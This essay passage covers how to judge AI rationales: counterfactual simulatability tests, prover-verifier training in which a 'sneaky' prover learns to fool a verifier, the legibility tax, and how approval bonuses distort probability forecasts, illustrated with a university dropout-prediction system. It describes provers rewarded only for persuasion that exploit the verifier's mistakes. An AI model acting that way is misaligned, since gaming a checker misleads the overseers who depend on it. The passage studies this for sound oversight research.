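If a rationale describes how a model decides, readers should be able to use it to predict the model's answer in a slightly different case. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) calls this counterfactual simulatability. It measures *generality*, which is whether readers can infer anything from an explanation about the model's answers to new inputs, and *precision*, which is whether those inferences are right.

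Some of a model's answers to changed questions are easy to predict without any explanation, so *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses two phases. The predictor first sees the original question, the model's answer and the changed question, and guesses the model's new answer. The predictor then sees the explanation and guesses again. The explanation's contribution is the improvement from the first guess to the second. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) also uses two phases, with both people and language models as predictors.

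In the tutoring case, an auditor could change "owes fees" to "fees paid" and ask readers whether the system would still predict failure. If the rationale attributes the prediction to unpaid fees but the system relied on the parents' occupations, readers will wrongly expect the prediction to change. The test is useful for contesting decisions because a rejected student wants to know what would have led to a different answer. The auditor can also run it without knowing who graduates.

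But the test measures how well people understand the model, and a predictable model can be wrong. A system that predicts failure for every student with unpaid fees would score perfectly with a one-sentence explanation. The result also depends on which cases the auditor changes and how. In the experiment on household electricity forecasts, explanations made false data harder to notice and didn't clearly help the judges with changed inputs.

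### Training a model to be checkable

Developers can train a model to write reasons that are easy to check, instead of grading finished rationales. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this at OpenAI with grade-school maths problems, in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. A small model, the verifier, learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A larger model, the prover, earned rewards for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in its helpful role and with wrong ones in its "sneaky" role. The researchers then trained a new verifier on solutions that included the sneaky ones, and repeated the process.

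The ideal result has two properties. *Completeness* means the helpful prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them. *Soundness* means the verifier rejects every wrong solution, including those written to fool it. In signal detection terms, the verifier has a hit rate of 1 and a false acceptance rate of 0.

Human contractors then had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. When the researchers trained the prover only to get answers right, the contractors became slower and less accurate. The solutions got longer, worked through the same problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. With verifier training, the contractors' accuracy improved over the rounds until they judged the solutions about as well as the original model's solutions, fewer of which were correct.

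The prover itself became less accurate, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". It solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% after training for correctness alone (Kim and Lee, 2026, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*). The verifier's size also mattered. Training became unstable when the verifier was 10,000 times smaller than the prover, and people found the solutions hard to judge when the two were the same size.

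In another version, the prover earned rewards only for convincing the verifier, much as a model might for pleasing human raters. It learned to exploit the verifier's mistakes, and in early rounds its accuracy fell below 20%. Retraining made the verifiers harder to fool, but a pilot study found no significant improvement in how well people judged the solutions. That study had design flaws, so the comparison with human judges is weak.

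Kim and Lee tried to avoid losing accuracy by dividing the work between two models. A solver learns to get the right answer, and a translator rewrites its solution in a checkable form without changing the answer. The solver got 57.0% of a set of maths problems right and the translated solutions got 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for a model trained in the ordinary game. These were small, old models, and Kim and Lee note that their version of the ordinary game didn't let the model reason first, which may have lowered its score. They didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check.

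A translation is also a post-hoc explanation. Kim and Lee call a translator faithful if it keeps the solver's answer, but the text may not describe how the solver found that answer. When the solver is wrong, the translator in their formal game is supposed to make the wrong answer convincing, so catching the error depends on the verifier.

The method needs problems with known answers, and Kirchner and colleagues expect it to be less relevant where such problems are too difficult or expensive to collect. A university could use its past students to train a verifier to recognise rationales that came with correct predictions. But a paragraph about unpaid fees doesn't contain steps that make its prediction right, as a maths solution does. The verifier would have to learn which facts are associated with dropping out, so it would be another statistical formula.

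Tying approval to correctness doesn't fully remove the distortion from a probability, either. Suppose the forecaster gains λA(p) if the student drops out and loses the same amount if the student stays. The best report is then

p = q + λ(2q − 1)A′(p)/2.

If λ is 0.2 and approval rises one for one, a forecaster who believes 60% reports 62%, a clear improvement on 70%, but one who believes 90% reports 98%.

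### When outcomes arrive late or never

Approval arrives as soon as someone reads the rationale, whereas accuracy may take years to measure. Suppose the university eventually scores only a share s of its forecasts, chosen at random, but pays the approval bonus on all of them. The expected accuracy payment shrinks by a factor of s, and the best report becomes

p = q + λA′(p)/(2s).

With the same bonus as before, the forecaster who believes 60% reports 80% if the university scores half the forecasts, and 100% if it scores a quarter. A forecaster who cares less about distant payments exaggerates in much the same way. An approval bonus that does little harm in a weekly contest can therefore badly distort forecasts about graduation. If the university chooses the scored cases at random, it can restore the balance between accuracy and approval by dividing the accuracy payment by s, the share of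 forecasts it scores.

Some forecasts of very slow outcomes can eventually be scored. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about events up to 25 years ahead. Specialists, for example, had beaten generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons. Such scoring is valuable for research, but it comes far too late to influence how the forecasters wrote their reasons.

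For the tutoring system, past students are the best substitute. The university can give the system the records of students who enrolled six years ago, without their results, and score its predictions immediately. The system must not have seen those results in training, and the test is less informative if courses or fees have changed since. Early results such as the March exam can then show whether the system still works for current students, if such results predicted dropping out in the past.

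Some predictions can't be checked because acting on them may change the outcome. If a student gets tutoring and graduates, nobody can say whether they would have dropped out without it. A lottery can help when there are too few places for everyone. With 40 borderline students and 20 places, the university could assign the places at random and score its predictions on the students who missed out. It still couldn't directly score predictions about how students it always tutors would do without tutoring, so forecasters would have little reason to be careful with those.

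Some forecasts will never have an outcome to check against, such as those about most startups that a funder rejects. An organisation can check whether a rationale's facts are correct, whether its probabilities add up and whether readers can predict the model's answers to changed cases, but a forecast can pass these tests and still be wrong. The organisation could also score forecasts against the judgments of a panel of experts who haven't read the rationales. That rewards forecasters for guessing what the panel will think, including any prejudices its members share. If the panel members read the rationales first, their verdict becomes another measure of approval.
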